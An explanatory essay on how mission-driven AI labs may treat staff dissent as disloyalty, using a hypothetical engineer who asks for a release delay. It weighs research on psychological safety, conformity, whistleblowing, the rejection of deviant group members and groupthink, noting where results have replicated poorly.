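# Conformity Pressure and the Treatment of Dissent as Disloyalty in Mission-Driven AI Labs

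## What does it mean to treat dissent as disloyalty?

Frontier labs train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Several say that their purpose is the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A mission-driven lab is one that justifies its work by a goal for humanity and recruits people who share that goal. Its staff argue about dates, budgets and test results, as in any workplace, but many also believe that they are working on one of the most important projects in history. That belief may affect whether they treat a colleague's criticism as a claim to check or as a sign that the colleague has stopped caring about the goal.

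### What the labs say they are for

OpenAI's Charter states its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* defines it as systems "generally smarter than humans". A system might meet the first definition but not the second if it could do most paid work but fell short of people in other ways. So even within one lab, two people who disagree about whether AGI is near may have different things in mind. Altman (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief executive, repeated the mission unchanged in *Our principles*.

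Google DeepMind's web page *Finding humour in AI* gives the lab's mission as "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". Elsewhere, Google DeepMind writes that AI, and eventually AGI, could drive "one of the greatest transformations in history". Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* gives the company's purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit, and describes the technology as a revolution that could change the course of history.

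### One request, four replies

Suppose an engineer at one of these labs cannot explain the scores from a safety test she ran, and a new model is due for release in a few days. She asks for a two-week delay to find out what happened. This is dissent in the plain sense, because she openly disagrees with a decision of her own group.

Her manager can tell her that she is mistaken because the scores come from a fault in the test software, and show her the log. He can also grant that the question is open but refuse anyway, because the lab would lose an important customer if it took the two weeks and he thinks the risk is small. She may find the second answer reckless, but both answers respond to her request, and she can dispute the log or the size of the risk.

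Now suppose he tells her that people have given up their weekends for this date and that she is undermining them. Or suppose he tells her that nobody who understood what the lab is trying to do would have asked, and that she might be happier somewhere else. In both replies he stops discussing the test and instead treats her as a threat to the team or as someone who does not belong. Treating dissent as disloyalty means responding to a criticism by questioning the critic's commitment or trustworthiness, without answering the criticism itself.

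So a critic can lose the argument and still have been treated fairly. Most requests for delay in most companies probably fail, and a refusal alone is not evidence of unfair treatment. A manager's complaint about teamwork isn't always an evasion, either. If the engineer had held back the scores for a month, her manager could fairly object to the timing, provided that somebody also looked at the scores. A lab can also have real grounds for distrusting an employee, for instance if she has copied files to take to a competitor, but it treats dissent as disloyalty when it distrusts her because she objected.

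In a mission-driven lab, a reply about the effects of a delay can easily become a reply about loyalty, largely because of the race argument, the claim that a lab must stay at the front because a less careful rival would otherwise lead. Suppose an engineer proposes a two-week delay and the manager replies that it would give such a rival two weeks. That reply is about the delay's effects, and the engineer can ask how close the rival is and whether it really is less careful. But a busy manager can go from saying "a delay would help them" to saying "you are helping them" without noticing the change.

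The engineer and her manager can both quote the mission statements, so these don't settle the matter. She can cite OpenAI's concern in its Charter about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", and its commitment to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Her manager can quote the Charter's claim that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would be insufficient. He could also point out that OpenAI was once nervous about publishing the weights (the trained parameters) of GPT-2, an early language model, and that Altman now calls that "a misplaced worry". This is a weak argument about a far more capable model, but it addresses whether caution is warranted, not her character.

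Anthropic asks its staff to treat the mission as the "final arbiter" of decisions and tells them that none of them are bystanders. It also asks them to assume "good intentions even in disagreement". A manager who took that last instruction literally could not tell the engineer that her request proves she does not belong. But making the mission the final arbiter can have the opposite effect, because an argument about two weeks easily becomes an argument about which of them is serving the mission. Published values show what a company asks for, but they are only weak evidence of how its managers behave under pressure.

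### Why she might never ask

The engineer may also say nothing. Conformity pressure is anything in a group that makes agreeing, or seeming to agree, easier than disagreeing. Nobody has to intend it. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson describes the ordinary risks of speaking up in a team. A person who admits an error or asks for help may look incompetent and make a bad impression on whoever decides about promotions, raises and project assignments. Edmondson was writing about workplaces in general, and people at an AI lab would face these risks even if it had no mission.

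Self-censorship is keeping back a doubt because of the expected reaction. The expectation is enough; the reaction need never come. In an earlier study of hospital teams, Edmondson found that members of some teams openly acknowledged drug errors while members of others kept them to themselves. One nurse explained that mistakes were serious because the drugs were toxic, so "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager". A nurse on another team in the same hospital said: "You get put on trial!" Both worked with dangerous drugs, and the nurse on the first team gave the danger as her reason for speaking. High stakes, then, do not by themselves make people quiet. (Hiding one's own mistake is of course a different thing from hiding a disagreement with the boss, though the fear may be similar.)

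Retaliation occurs when a lab punishes someone for raising a concern. If colleagues who saw or heard about the punishment then keep quiet about their own concerns, that is a chilling effect. For example, an engineer who saw a colleague lose a project after making a request may decide not to make a similar one, even if nobody has threatened her.

Someone who sees a strange score may also stay silent for reasons other than fear. She may trust a senior researcher who has seen the same scores and isn't worried, or she may have forgotten. Edmondson cites work by Stasser and Titus (1987), which found that groups mostly discuss information all their members already hold, so a strange score only one person has seen can go unmentioned even in a friendly meeting. An outsider who hears that nobody objected to a release can't tell why people stayed silent, and it would be a mistake to count every silence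 as suppressed dissent.

According to Edmondson, she would be more likely to ask if her team had psychological safety, defined as "a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking". This means confidence that the team will not embarrass, reject or punish someone for speaking up. Psychological safety belongs to a team rather than a person, often goes unspoken, and can differ between neighbouring teams. A team can be close without having it, which makes disagreement hard. Edmondson gives the familiar example of groupthink, Irving Janis's name for poor decisions by close groups that value agreement above testing their options.

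She tested the idea on 51 work teams in a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety did more of what she calls learning behaviour, such as seeking feedback, talking about errors and experimenting. She had also expected team efficacy, a team's confidence in its ability to get results, to have an effect, reasoning that people speak up when they think the team can use what they say. But team efficacy showed no association with learning behaviour once she controlled for psychological safety. The result is an association in one company, and talking about errors on a production team is quite different from telling executives to postpone a launch. The engineer might feel safe among the ten people she works with but not in the meeting that sets the launch date.

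### Belonging, and changing one's mind

Some people would feel the engineer's objection more keenly than others, depending partly on how strongly they identify with the lab. The standard definition of identification in management research is "the perception of oneness with or belongingness to an organization". In *Antecedents of Organizational Identification*, Weisman, Wu and colleagues (2022) reviewed 394 articles on what produces it. Employees tend to identify more strongly with organisations that they see as prestigious, distinctive or socially responsible, and one of the studies linked identification to perceived social responsibility but not to perceived financial performance. Frontier labs seem to fit that description, but the review covers organisations in general, so applying it to AI labs is an inference.

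Researchers often measure how strongly people identify with their organisation by asking them to rate six statements by Mael and Ashforth, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. *The Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility on Workplace Safety* gives one of them as "When someone criticizes my organization, it feels like a personal insult". That is close to treating dissent as disloyalty, but the statement doesn't specify who is criticising, and people may react quite differently to an outsider's attack than to a colleague's doubt. Taking criticism personally is also part of how the scale measures identification, so a finding that strong identifiers take criticism personally would be partly circular. Identification also has benefits that labs understandably want. Weisman and colleagues cite studies that link it to greater effort, better performance and less harmful behaviour at work.

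If the engineer withdraws her request, she may have changed her mind, or she may only have stopped saying what she thinks. The social psychologist Herbert Kelman studied this difference for much of his career. In *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, Kelman (2006) recalls an experiment from his doctoral work in which seventh-grade students heard a message about comic books that went against their own views and then wrote essays giving their opinion. Some were strongly encouraged to side with the message and promised a sure reward for doing so, while others had much more freedom. The students under pressure sided with the message more often in their essays. But questionnaires given before and after showed that the freer students' attitudes changed more, even among those whose essays had not conformed.

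In a later experiment, Kelman played Black college freshmen one of four recorded interviews about the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. One speaker came across as having power over rewards and punishments, one as someone the students would want to be associated with, one as credible, and one as none of these. The students then filled in questionnaires under varying conditions. Agreement with the powerful speaker depended on whether he could see the answers, and Kelman called this compliance. Agreement with the attractive speaker depended on whether the students had him in mind, even if he couldn't see the answers, and Kelman called this identification. Agreement with the credible speaker depended on neither, and Kelman called this internalization. He uses "identification" for a way of being influenced, whereas the management researchers use it for a lasting attachment to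 an organisation.

If the engineer drops the matter in the meeting and tells a friend that evening that the lab should have waited, she has complied. If the log convinced her, she will give the same opinion at home or in her next job. She may also sincerely agree for as long as she thinks of herself as one of the team, then become less sure after a month away. She would sound the same in the meeting in all three cases. Unanimity in the meeting is therefore poor evidence that everyone agrees. It is equally poor evidence of pressure, because people who share a view may have heard good reasons for it. Kelman built his model for single messages to students and only later extended it to long relationships, so in a lab it is more useful for drawing distinctions than for making predictions.

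### Leaving, leaking and blowing the whistle

The engineer could also resign. Resigning differs from dissent because she may leave quietly and for a better salary, and if she publishes her reasons afterwards, she does so as a former member. She could leak, which means passing on confidential information without permission, for example by sending the scores to a journalist. Or she could blow the whistle, which means revealing something she believes to be wrongful, illegal or unsafe, either inside the company to its compliance staff or outside it to a regulator or the press.

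An engineer's email is a leak if it discloses something without permission, and it may also be whistleblowing, depending on what it reveals. The lab will tend to call it a leak, while the engineer's supporters will call it whistleblowing, and the label matters a good deal. Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, for instance, protects workers who make certain disclosures in the public interest, so the two sides then argue about which disclosures qualify. Many worries about AI don't fit the usual categories well. There may be no law against releasing a model after a puzzling test, in which case the engineer has a danger to report but perhaps no offence.

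The lab also has a serious case for confidentiality. Test results can contain trade secrets or show an outsider how to misuse the model, and a company that cannot keep anything confidential will probably share less with its own staff. Both sides can again cite the Charter. It says OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", which a critic can read as a reason to go outside when the company won't listen. It also says OpenAI expects "safety and security concerns" to reduce what it publishes, which managers can read as a reason for secrecy. Even the distinction between internal and external dissent is unclear. A message to a company-wide channel with thousands of readers is formally internal, but its author may well expect it to reach the press.

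### Two kinds of dissenter

The engineer belongs to the safety-worried staff, employees who think their lab takes too much risk with the technology. A colleague of hers might instead be a sceptic, who doubts that AGI is near, or that the lab's current methods will ever reach it, and thinks the company is committing its money and its best people to a mistake. She objects to how the lab handles a technology she considers momentous, while he doubts that it is as momentous as the lab believes. A person can be both, for example by thinking that AGI is distant and today's products are harmful.

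Both of them threaten the race argument, because she thinks racing is dangerous and he sees much less to race for. Yet the same lab can welcome one and shun the other. Where safety is the official purpose, colleagues may refuse her request, but they share the concern behind it. His doubt challenges the reason many of them took the job. In a lab under pressure to ship, he may well be the more welcome of the two. She is asking for two weeks that nobody wants to give, while he can be useful to a manager who would like to hear that the model is only a product and the odd scores are nothing to worry about.

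A general invitation to criticise is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which criticism people have in mind. Altman writes that it is "very fair to critique us on every decision". That covers the engineer's request, which concerns a decision, but it is unclear whether it also covers the sceptic's complaint about the belief behind hundreds of decisions. This reading may put more weight on the wording than Altman intended.

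## Why can disagreement feel like betrayal in a group with a mission?

Suppose the engineer does ask for her two weeks, in the meeting that sets the launch date. This can go badly even if nobody in the room is a bully. Social psychologists have studied how groups treat a member who disagrees since the early 1950s, and their work suggests several ways in which her question about test scores could lead her colleagues to doubt her. None of their experiments took place inside an AI lab. Most had students or paid online participants do a short task with strangers, and some of the best-known results have held up badly when other researchers repeated the experiments. This research is a fair guide to what could happen in that meeting, but it doesn't reliably show how often it happens.

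### Holding up an agreement

A group that is trying to agree tends to turn against a member who prevents agreement. In 1951 Stanley Schachter planted a person in discussion groups who kept disagreeing with everyone else. The members' votes afterward showed that they rejected this person. Psychologists often explain this by saying that a split threatens both the group's goal and its members' confidence that they see things correctly.

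Wesselmann and colleagues repeated Schachter's study in 2014. FORRT's *Deviation, rejection, and communication*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. Members again voted against the dissenter, but the effect was smaller than in the original. The committee result did not replicate, and the pattern of conversation only tended in the same direction as the original.

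As in this set-up, the group at the launch meeting needs a single decision, and one person is holding it up. But members of a discussion group know almost nothing about the dissenter except the disagreement, while the engineer's colleagues may have worked with her for three years and remember the time she was right. She also has scores that anyone in the room can look at, so the group could settle the matter without getting rid of her.

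A deadline seems to make groups less tolerant of dissent. Kruglanski and Webster (1991) studied groups of Israeli scouts choosing where to camp. In each group, a person working for the researchers disagreed with the others. The scouts rejected this person more strongly when time was short. An objection that a group would tolerate early in a discussion can therefore annoy it close to the decision, even if the objection is just as good.

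A launch date is a deadline of this kind, so the comparison is close. It fits the belief that AGI is near less well, because a deadline some years away leaves plenty of time to check a test, and a person who thinks AGI is both close and dangerous has an unusually good reason to want the strange scores explained. Still, people who expect AGI within a few years may feel that every meeting is close to the deadline, and the pressure on the lab's staff would go on from one launch to the next, while the scouts' pressure ended once they had picked a site. The belief probably matters most when people also think that a lost week can't be made up.

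The sceptic would be in a different position because he disputes the deadline, while the engineer accepts that time is short and still asks to use some of it.

### A bad colleague or a candid one

The engineer is an insider, and some research suggests this will count against her, while other research suggests it will help.

Marques, Yzerbyt and Leyens (1988) described the black sheep effect. In their first experiment, Belgian participants rated a likeable Belgian above a likeable North African, but an unlikeable Belgian below an unlikeable North African. The psychologists Lewis and Sherman explain this harshness as a way for people to keep a good opinion of their group, and so of themselves. A later experiment found the effect only for traits that helped to define the group. At a mission-driven lab, that would mean colleagues could forgive an engineer more easily for being disorganised than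 for seeming not to care about the mission.

If this explanation is right, people who identify strongly with their group should be the harshest. *Black sheep and expectancy violation* reports some support from a live encounter in which White participants played a team game with a Black or a White partner and then judged the partner. They judged White partners more extremely than Black partners, but the difference was reliable only when the partner played badly. The pattern was clearest among participants who identified strongly as White.

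*Group Membership and Deviance Punishment* (Bonetto, Carsel and colleagues, 2023) gives good reason to be cautious about the idea that people judge deviant members of their own group more harshly than outsiders. It combined six studies from France and the United States, with 1,132 participants in total, and found practically no difference. The gap was 0.01 of a standard deviation, with a margin of error from -0.07 to 0.06. In three of the studies, Americans read an invented news story about a fight between basketball fans at the 2016 Olympics, started by either American or foreign fans. They then said how much they blamed the fans who had started it and what fine they would impose, up to $1,000. In the French studies, participants judged a homophobic or dogmatic person from either their own group or another one. Two of the studies also measured how strongly participants identified as American.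 The theory predicts that strong identifiers will be especially harsh on their own side's fans, but the results either showed no reliable sign of this or pointed the other way.

The older experiments were also small. Bonetto and colleagues mention one that divided 37 people among four groups, and small published studies tend to exaggerate effects. They note that they did not repeat the full black sheep experiment, which also compares well-behaved insiders with well-behaved outsiders. A rowdy fan on another continent also doesn't threaten anyone's work. Still, the black sheep effect is too uncertain to explain much of what happens at a lab. It also concerns members who have done something bad. The engineer has asked for two weeks, so the effect could apply to her only if her colleagues already saw the request as a kind of misconduct.

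Research on criticism itself is more favourable to her. People are more receptive to criticism of their group from a member than to the same criticism from an outsider. Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson (2002) named this the "intergroup sensitivity effect", and *Moderators of the Intergroup Sensitivity Effect* calls it well established. So if a journalist and the engineer both ask about the scores, the engineer should get the better hearing. This doesn't contradict the black sheep effect, since a critic is not necessarily a bad member. But the advantage is modest because it is only over an outside critic, and a colleague who says nothing may well be more popular than either of them.

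Insiders plausibly have this advantage because people assume they mean well. If so, the engineer would keep it only as long as her colleagues believed she wanted the lab to succeed. A manager who tells her she might be happier somewhere else is questioning whether she does.

Rivalry could also undermine the advantage that insiders have over outsiders when they criticize a group. *United we stand* (Ariyanto, Hornsey and Gallois, 2010) reports that the size of this advantage depends on conflict with another group. Members of a group in conflict may become as wary of criticism from inside as from outside. The race argument keeps a lab's staff constantly aware of a rival, so they may react in the same way.

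Rival labs are less sharply divided than the sides in many conflicts, such as those between hostile nations. An engineer can take a job at a competitor next year, and some of the people she would work with there may be old friends. This mobility might also make colleagues more suspicious of a critic, since it is easier to imagine that she is already planning to leave for the rival.

### The colleagues who signed off

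Some people in the meeting approved the scores last week. When the engineer asks for a delay, she implies, whether she means to or not, that they should have asked for one first.

*The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (Monin, Sawyer and Marquez, 2008) tested whether people resent someone who refuses on principle to do what they themselves have done. In one version, participants played detective and chose a burglar from three suspects. The researchers had written the descriptions so that the only Black suspect looked guilty, and most participants chose him. They then saw a form supposedly filled in by another participant, who had either chosen the same suspect or refused to choose and called the task offensive. In the third of the four studies, which analyzed data from 117 men, those who had made the accusation themselves rated the obedient person 1.63 on average and the rebel 0.53. Men who had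 only observed the task showed no reliable preference.

As Minson and Monin summarise it in *Do-gooder derogation* (2011), the participants who had accused the Black suspect expected the rebel to dislike them, and this expectation accounted for their dislike of him. This fits the fourth study, in which people rejected the rebel less if they had first written about a value of theirs that made them feel good about themselves.

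Replications have given the result little support. A large project that repeated experiments from 100 psychology papers chose the fourth study and ran it online. *Resenting moral rebels* (Reinhart, 2017) reports a sample of 75 people in three groups. Participants again rated the obedient person higher, at 0.98 against 0.27 for the rebel, but a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten even if there were no real difference. Monin objected that the researchers had replaced an eight-minute essay in a laboratory with a short online question. Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 43)*, a critical review of the whole original paper, notes that the replication was too small and that the second of the original studies also missed the usual standard for a reliable result. It concludes that the main hypothesis still needs a convincing demonstration. FORRT's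 *The rejection of moral rebels* lists a second replication, from a student project, and classes both as failures.

If the effect is real, it fits staff who worry about safety fairly well. The colleagues most likely to feel reproached are those who share the engineer's values and approved the release anyway, since someone who cares little about safety has nothing to feel guilty about. The effect would also help to explain why the same employee can look brave to a newspaper reader, who never had to approve anything, and self-righteous to her old team. But her reproach is much milder than the one in the experiment, because she is asking for time, while the rebel all but called the other participants racists. She can soften it further by saying that the problem only became visible this week.

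Groups do not always resent a moral objection. Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) describe mixed evidence. Some studies of punishment suggest that an objector can reaffirm shared values, and that people who see this respond warmly. A review by Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) draws a similar contrast. People who took part in something questionable often disparage the person who speaks out, but groups whose members can report one another become more cooperative and less selfish. At a lab whose official purpose is safety, the engineer could remind her colleagues of what they came to do, though whether they feel reminded or accused may depend largely on whether they have already signed.

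### What the manager makes of it

The engineer's manager writes her performance review, so his opinion of her matters more than most. In *The risks and rewards of speaking up*, Ethan Burris (2012) studied how managers respond to challenging voice, which aims to change accepted policies or practices, and supportive voice, which aims to defend them (Institute for Public Relations, *Upward Communication*). The first of his three studies used data from 281 restaurant managers and their supervisors, and the other two were experiments. He found that managers rated people who challenged policies or practices as worse performers than people who defended them, and endorsed the challengers' ideas less.

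Burris also found that perceived loyalty and perceived threat each helped explain the difference. The way people spoke up affected both impressions, and those impressions were related to how managers judged the speakers and their ideas. Of the research described here, this study comes closest to examining the treatment of dissent as disloyalty, because Burris measured how loyal the speaker seemed. The restaurant data alone could reflect weak performers complaining more. The experiments make that less likely, since an experimenter can decide which kind of comment a manager hears.

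The engineer's request is a challenge because the launch date is an accepted plan. It is also a warning about possible harm to the organisation, which MacMillan et al. (2020) call prohibitive voice and distinguish from suggestions for improvement. They note that a listener can find either kind challenging. But the engineer may be able to present her warning as support. If the lab requires someone to explain odd safety scores before a release, she is defending existing policy and her manager is the one who wants to change it. Someone who doubts the mission cannot present their dissent this way, because no lab has a policy of doubting its own mission.

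The comparison with restaurants is imperfect. A supervisor in a restaurant chain may have little use for an employee who doubts the procedures, but a lab pays researchers to find faults in its models, so it would make little sense to rate them poorly for doing so. This should protect the engineer when she reports the scores, but it may protect her less when she asks for the delay, because she is then questioning someone else's business decision.

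Being on good terms with her manager might not help a dissenting employee as much as she hopes. The University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee manager relationships* describes research in which leaders were no more receptive to challenging messages from employees with whom they had a strong relationship, though the researchers had expected them to be. Those employees were also no more likely to speak up. Labs whose staff share a cause may have many warm relationships, and their managers could easily assume that people who like each other will also tell each other bad news.

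### Fairness to outsiders and loyalty to the team

Now suppose the engineer discovers something worse than a decision she disagrees with. A teammate reran the safety test until the model passed and reported only the last run. She can tell the head of the lab or keep it to herself, and this time both she and her colleagues feel the pull of loyalty.

*The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) treats this choice as a conflict between fairness and loyalty. Fairness requires treating everyone the same, so she should report the teammate as she would a stranger, but loyalty requires her to favour her own side. In the paper's first study, 83 online participants rated how likely they would be to report offences ranging from taking a dollar out of a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. Those who valued fairness more than loyalty were somewhat more willing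 to report (a correlation of 0.28). Neither value predicted willingness on its own, so the priority people gave one over the other seemed to matter. Participants were also less willing to report people they were close to, with average ratings falling from 5.32 for a stranger to 4.27 for a close relative on a scale from 1 to 7.

The researchers then tried to change people's priorities by asking 142 participants to write short essays on why justice matters more than loyalty, or the reverse. Average willingness to report was 4.98 among those who wrote in favor of justice and 4.47 among those who wrote in favor of loyalty. The essays clearly affected willingness to report friends and relatives but had almost no effect for strangers, presumably because people feel they owe strangers little loyalty. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 151 people and presented the essays as a separate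 study, they found a similar but smaller difference.

Another 135 people recalled a time when they had either reported someone they knew or decided not to. Those who had reported the person rated fairness at 7.98 out of 10 as a reason and loyalty at 4.72. Those who had kept quiet rated fairness at 4.51 and loyalty at 7.55, though people may recast their motives afterwards and cite loyalty when they were afraid. In the last study, 157 participants wrote about fairness or loyalty among online workers and then saw a careless piece of work, supposedly by the previous participant. They could say that this person had broken the rules and should not take part in future studies. Their average answer was 4.36 out of 7 after the fairness essay and 3.72 after the loyalty essay.

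This is real behaviour, but the participants risked nothing by reporting an anonymous typist. The engineer would be reporting someone she has lunch with, and might lose her own job for it. In a newspaper article on the research, Waytz, Dungan and Young warn that a five-minute writing task won't make government contractors leak secrets. The finding about closeness probably carries over best to a lab, because people who work long hours together in small teams develop the kind of relationship that makes them reluctant to report each other.

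A mission could counteract that. Borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Richard Rorty, Waytz and colleagues suggest describing whistleblowing as a "larger loyalty" to society as a whole. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that whistleblowers often have to choose between loyalties, as well as between loyalty and fairness. They expect reporting to become easier when employees think of the wider groups they belong to, not only the narrow ones. On that view, it should be easy to report a faked test at a lab that tells its staff to work for humanity.

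The race argument can cancel this advantage. An accountant who reports fraud at her firm can say that she put the public before the company. At the lab, the teammate can answer that the public will be much worse off if the careless rival wins, so protecting the lab protects the public. If the engineer accepts this, she will think that loyalty to the public and loyalty to the lab both require her to keep quiet. She could reply that a lab that fakes its safety tests is no longer the careful one. That is a strong reply, but she would be making it to people who have relied on the opposite assumption for years. No experiment has tested whether a mission has this effect.

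### From the mission to the feeling of betrayal

These mechanisms could follow one another in a single afternoon. The engineer's colleagues came for the mission, and many of them feel the lab is part of who they are. They think the launch matters and time is short, so they badly want the date settled, and she reopens the question. They also think a less careful lab is close behind. Once somebody says so, the two weeks she wants seem like help for the rival. The two people who approved the scores feel accused of carelessness, and they find it more comfortable to question her motives than their own approval. Her manager, who has to answer for the date, doesn't think she is a traitor, but she seems to him less committed than the people who said nothing. He remembers this when he writes her review. A colleague who had noticed the same scores watches this and decides he owes it to the team not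 to mention them.

By the end, people who never meant to punish her no longer assume she is on their side. Each may have had a decent reason. The rival might really be close, and the manager might have promised the date to a customer.

No study has followed this whole sequence, and the evidence for its parts is uneven. The manager's reaction has the best support, with data from real workplaces as well as experiments. The effect of a deadline is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from scouts choosing a campsite, and the resentment of people who signed off may not be a reliable effect. Not every step has to happen, since the deadline alone could lead an anxious manager to decide that the dissenter isn't committed. The full sequence is less likely. If it had five independent steps, each with a 70 per cent chance (an invented figure), all five would happen only about one time in six.

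These experiments may overstate or understate how strongly people in a real AI lab would reject a dissenter. Strangers lose nothing by rejecting one, while the engineer's colleagues will need her when the next model breaks, which should restrain them. But her colleagues also have careers, shares and years of shared work at stake, which could make them react more strongly than strangers would. Schachter's experiment is also more than seventy years old, and Bonetto and colleagues raise the possibility that people now punish deviance differently.

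A lab could test this explanation against its own records. If the explanation is right, the same request should get a colder reply in the week after a rival's release than in a quiet month, and a colder reply from people who approved the results than from people who never saw them. If the replies depend only on the quality of the evidence, the explanation is wrong for that lab.

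## Does commitment to a group silence people or make them speak up?

The colleague who noticed the strange scores thought he owed it to the team to keep quiet, while the engineer thought she owed it to the team to ask her question. If both of them care about the lab, commitment can evidently lead people either to stay silent or to speak up, and psychologists disagree about which it usually does. Irving Janis, who
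 set out his theory of groupthink in 1972, thought that closeness tends to keep people from voicing doubts. Dominic Packer has argued since 2008 that the most committed members are often the ones who object, as long as they think the group is harming itself.

### How often people go along with a majority

Neither theorist doubts that people often go along with a group. Solomon Asch measured this in the 1950s. A participant sat with six to eight other people and said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The others were working for Asch, and on most trials they all gave the same wrong answer before the participant's turn. People who did the task without this pressure made almost no mistakes. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports that Asch's 123 participants gave wrong answers 36.8 per cent of the time on trials where the group was wrong.

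When Ušto and colleagues repeated Asch's experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina in 2019, participants followed the majority on 35.4 per cent of the critical trials, according to FORRT's *Studies of independence and conformity*. This is a share of answers, so it doesn't mean that a third of people are conformists. Most answers were right even under pressure. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* adds that 59 per cent of the participants followed the majority at least once, so about four in ten never did. Asch also found that a single ally who gave the right answer cut conformity to roughly a quarter of its usual level. If the colleague who saw the scores had spoken up, the engineer would have had such an ally.

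Bond and Smith's *Culture and Conformity* (1996) pooled 133 experiments like Asch's, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. The average error rate was 29 per cent, and rates ranged from 0 to 60 per cent. Strict replications averaged 25 per cent, somewhat below Asch's figure. Conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s.

Bond and Smith also compared different kinds of majority, which bears more closely on commitment. In the American studies, people conformed less to a majority from a group they didn't belong to, but it made little difference whether the majority were friends or strangers. This is weak evidence that closeness doesn't matter, because only ten of the 133 experiments used friends or acquaintances, and a Japanese study that compared friends and strangers directly found much more conformity among friends. American participants also conformed about as much when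 the majority would never learn their answers. Few experiments tested this, but the result counts against the view that fear of the group's reaction explains all conformity.

Franzen and Mader repeated the line task with 210 students in Bern, each facing five people who worked for the researchers. The error rate was 33 per cent, and it fell to 25 per cent among students who earned a Swiss franc for every correct answer. They then asked the students five yes-or-no questions about politics. On one of these, 72 per cent of the students supported more power for trade unions when everyone else did, compared with 29 per cent when everyone else opposed it. The gap averaged 38 percentage points across the five questions. Franzen and Mader point out that the students were among strangers and may rarely have thought about these questions. People at a frontier lab have usually thought about AGI a great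 deal, so their stated opinions may be harder to shift.

Whether people think for themselves when a decision matters seems to depend on how hard the question is. In a 1996 experiment by Baron, Vandello and Brunsman, which Franzen and Mader describe, ninety people did eyewitness tasks, such as picking someone out of a line-up, after two others had given the same wrong answer. The chance of winning money cut conformity by about half, to 15 per cent, when the task was easy, and increased it when the task was hard. The sample was small and other studies of rewards have had conflicting results, but the pattern makes sense, because someone who badly wants the right answer and can't work it out has good reason to look at what others think. The engineer's scores are a hard case of this kind, because nobody in the meeting knows what they mean and everyone thinks the answer matters.

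### Janis's model of groupthink

Asch's participants had no attachment to the people around them, so his experiments can't show what attachment does. Janis studied groups whose members knew and respected one another, mostly American presidents and their advisers. He thought that groupthink required a cohesive group, one whose members valued belonging and wanted to stay, but that cohesion alone wasn't enough. Groupthink became more likely if the group was also cut off from outside advice, had a leader who pushed a favourite option, lacked a settled method for comparing options, or was made up of people with similar backgrounds and beliefs. The risk rose further under stress, when members faced an outside threat and saw little hope of finding a better plan than their leader's. A recent failure, a very difficult decision or a moral dilemma could add to the stress by lowering their confidence.

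Under these conditions Janis expected eight symptoms. The examples beside them are invented and set in the launch meeting.

| Symptom | How it might look at a lab |
|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | The team has never released a dangerous model and assumes it never will |
| Belief in the group's own morality | Members think a lab founded for the good of humanity can't be acting recklessly |
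| Collective rationalisation | One person after another offers a reason why the scores don't matter |
| Stereotypes of outsiders | The team writes off its rivals as careless and its critics as ignorant |
| Self-censorship | The colleague who saw the same scores keeps quiet |
| Illusion of unanimity | The person in the chair takes his silence for agreement |
| Direct pressure on dissenters | Somebody asks the engineer whose side she is on |
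| Self-appointed "mindguards" | A deputy tells her beforehand not to trouble the chief executive with this |

Janis then predicted faults in how the group decides. It considers too few options and doesn't think hard about its goals. It fails to examine the risks of the plan it prefers and never reconsiders options it dropped early. It gathers too little information, pays most attention to facts that support the plan, and doesn't prepare for the plan to fail. In the engineer's meeting, the team might never discuss releasing the model to only a few customers, or decide who would withdraw it if something went wrong.

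Janis's best-known case is the Bay of Pigs. In April 1961 President Kennedy approved a CIA plan to land about 1,400 Cuban exiles in Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within three days. Kennedy's adviser Arthur Schlesinger had objected in writing but said little in the meetings. The president's brother Robert took him aside and told him to stop pressing the point because the president had made up his mind. Macmillan Learning's *Mitt Romney and the Social Psychology of Dissent* recounts that Schlesinger later reproached himself "for having kept so silent during those crucial discussions". Janis saw Schlesinger's silence as self-censorship and Robert Kennedy as a mindguard.

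### Which parts survived testing

Janis's case is persuasive, but it would be even if he were wrong. Suppose 80 of every 100 disastrous decisions came from close groups in which someone had kept a doubt to themselves. This would look like strong evidence for groupthink. But if the same were true of 80 of every 100 successful decisions, closeness and unspoken doubts wouldn't help predict which decisions fail. Someone who studies only disasters can't discover this. Knowing the outcome also affects what a historian notices in the records, and people who took part in a failure have a reason to remember being worried at the time.

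Janis saw part of the problem and compared the failures he studied with two decisions he thought were well made, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. But he still chose them knowing how they had turned out. The missile crisis is still interesting because Kennedy relied on several of the men who had advised him on the Bay of Pigs, and they already knew each other by then. According to Janis, Kennedy had changed the way they worked, which suggests that procedure mattered more than closeness.

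In 1979, Philip Tetlock tried a more systematic comparison by scoring public statements from leaders involved in some of the decisions Janis had classed as good or bad. In the cases Janis blamed on groupthink, the leaders described the issues in simpler terms and spoke more favourably of their own side, as the theory implies, but they weren't reliably more hostile to their opponents. Scoring statements left less room than a narrative to fit the evidence to the theory. However, Tetlock still relied on Janis's choice of cases, and public statements are an uncertain guide to what people say in private.

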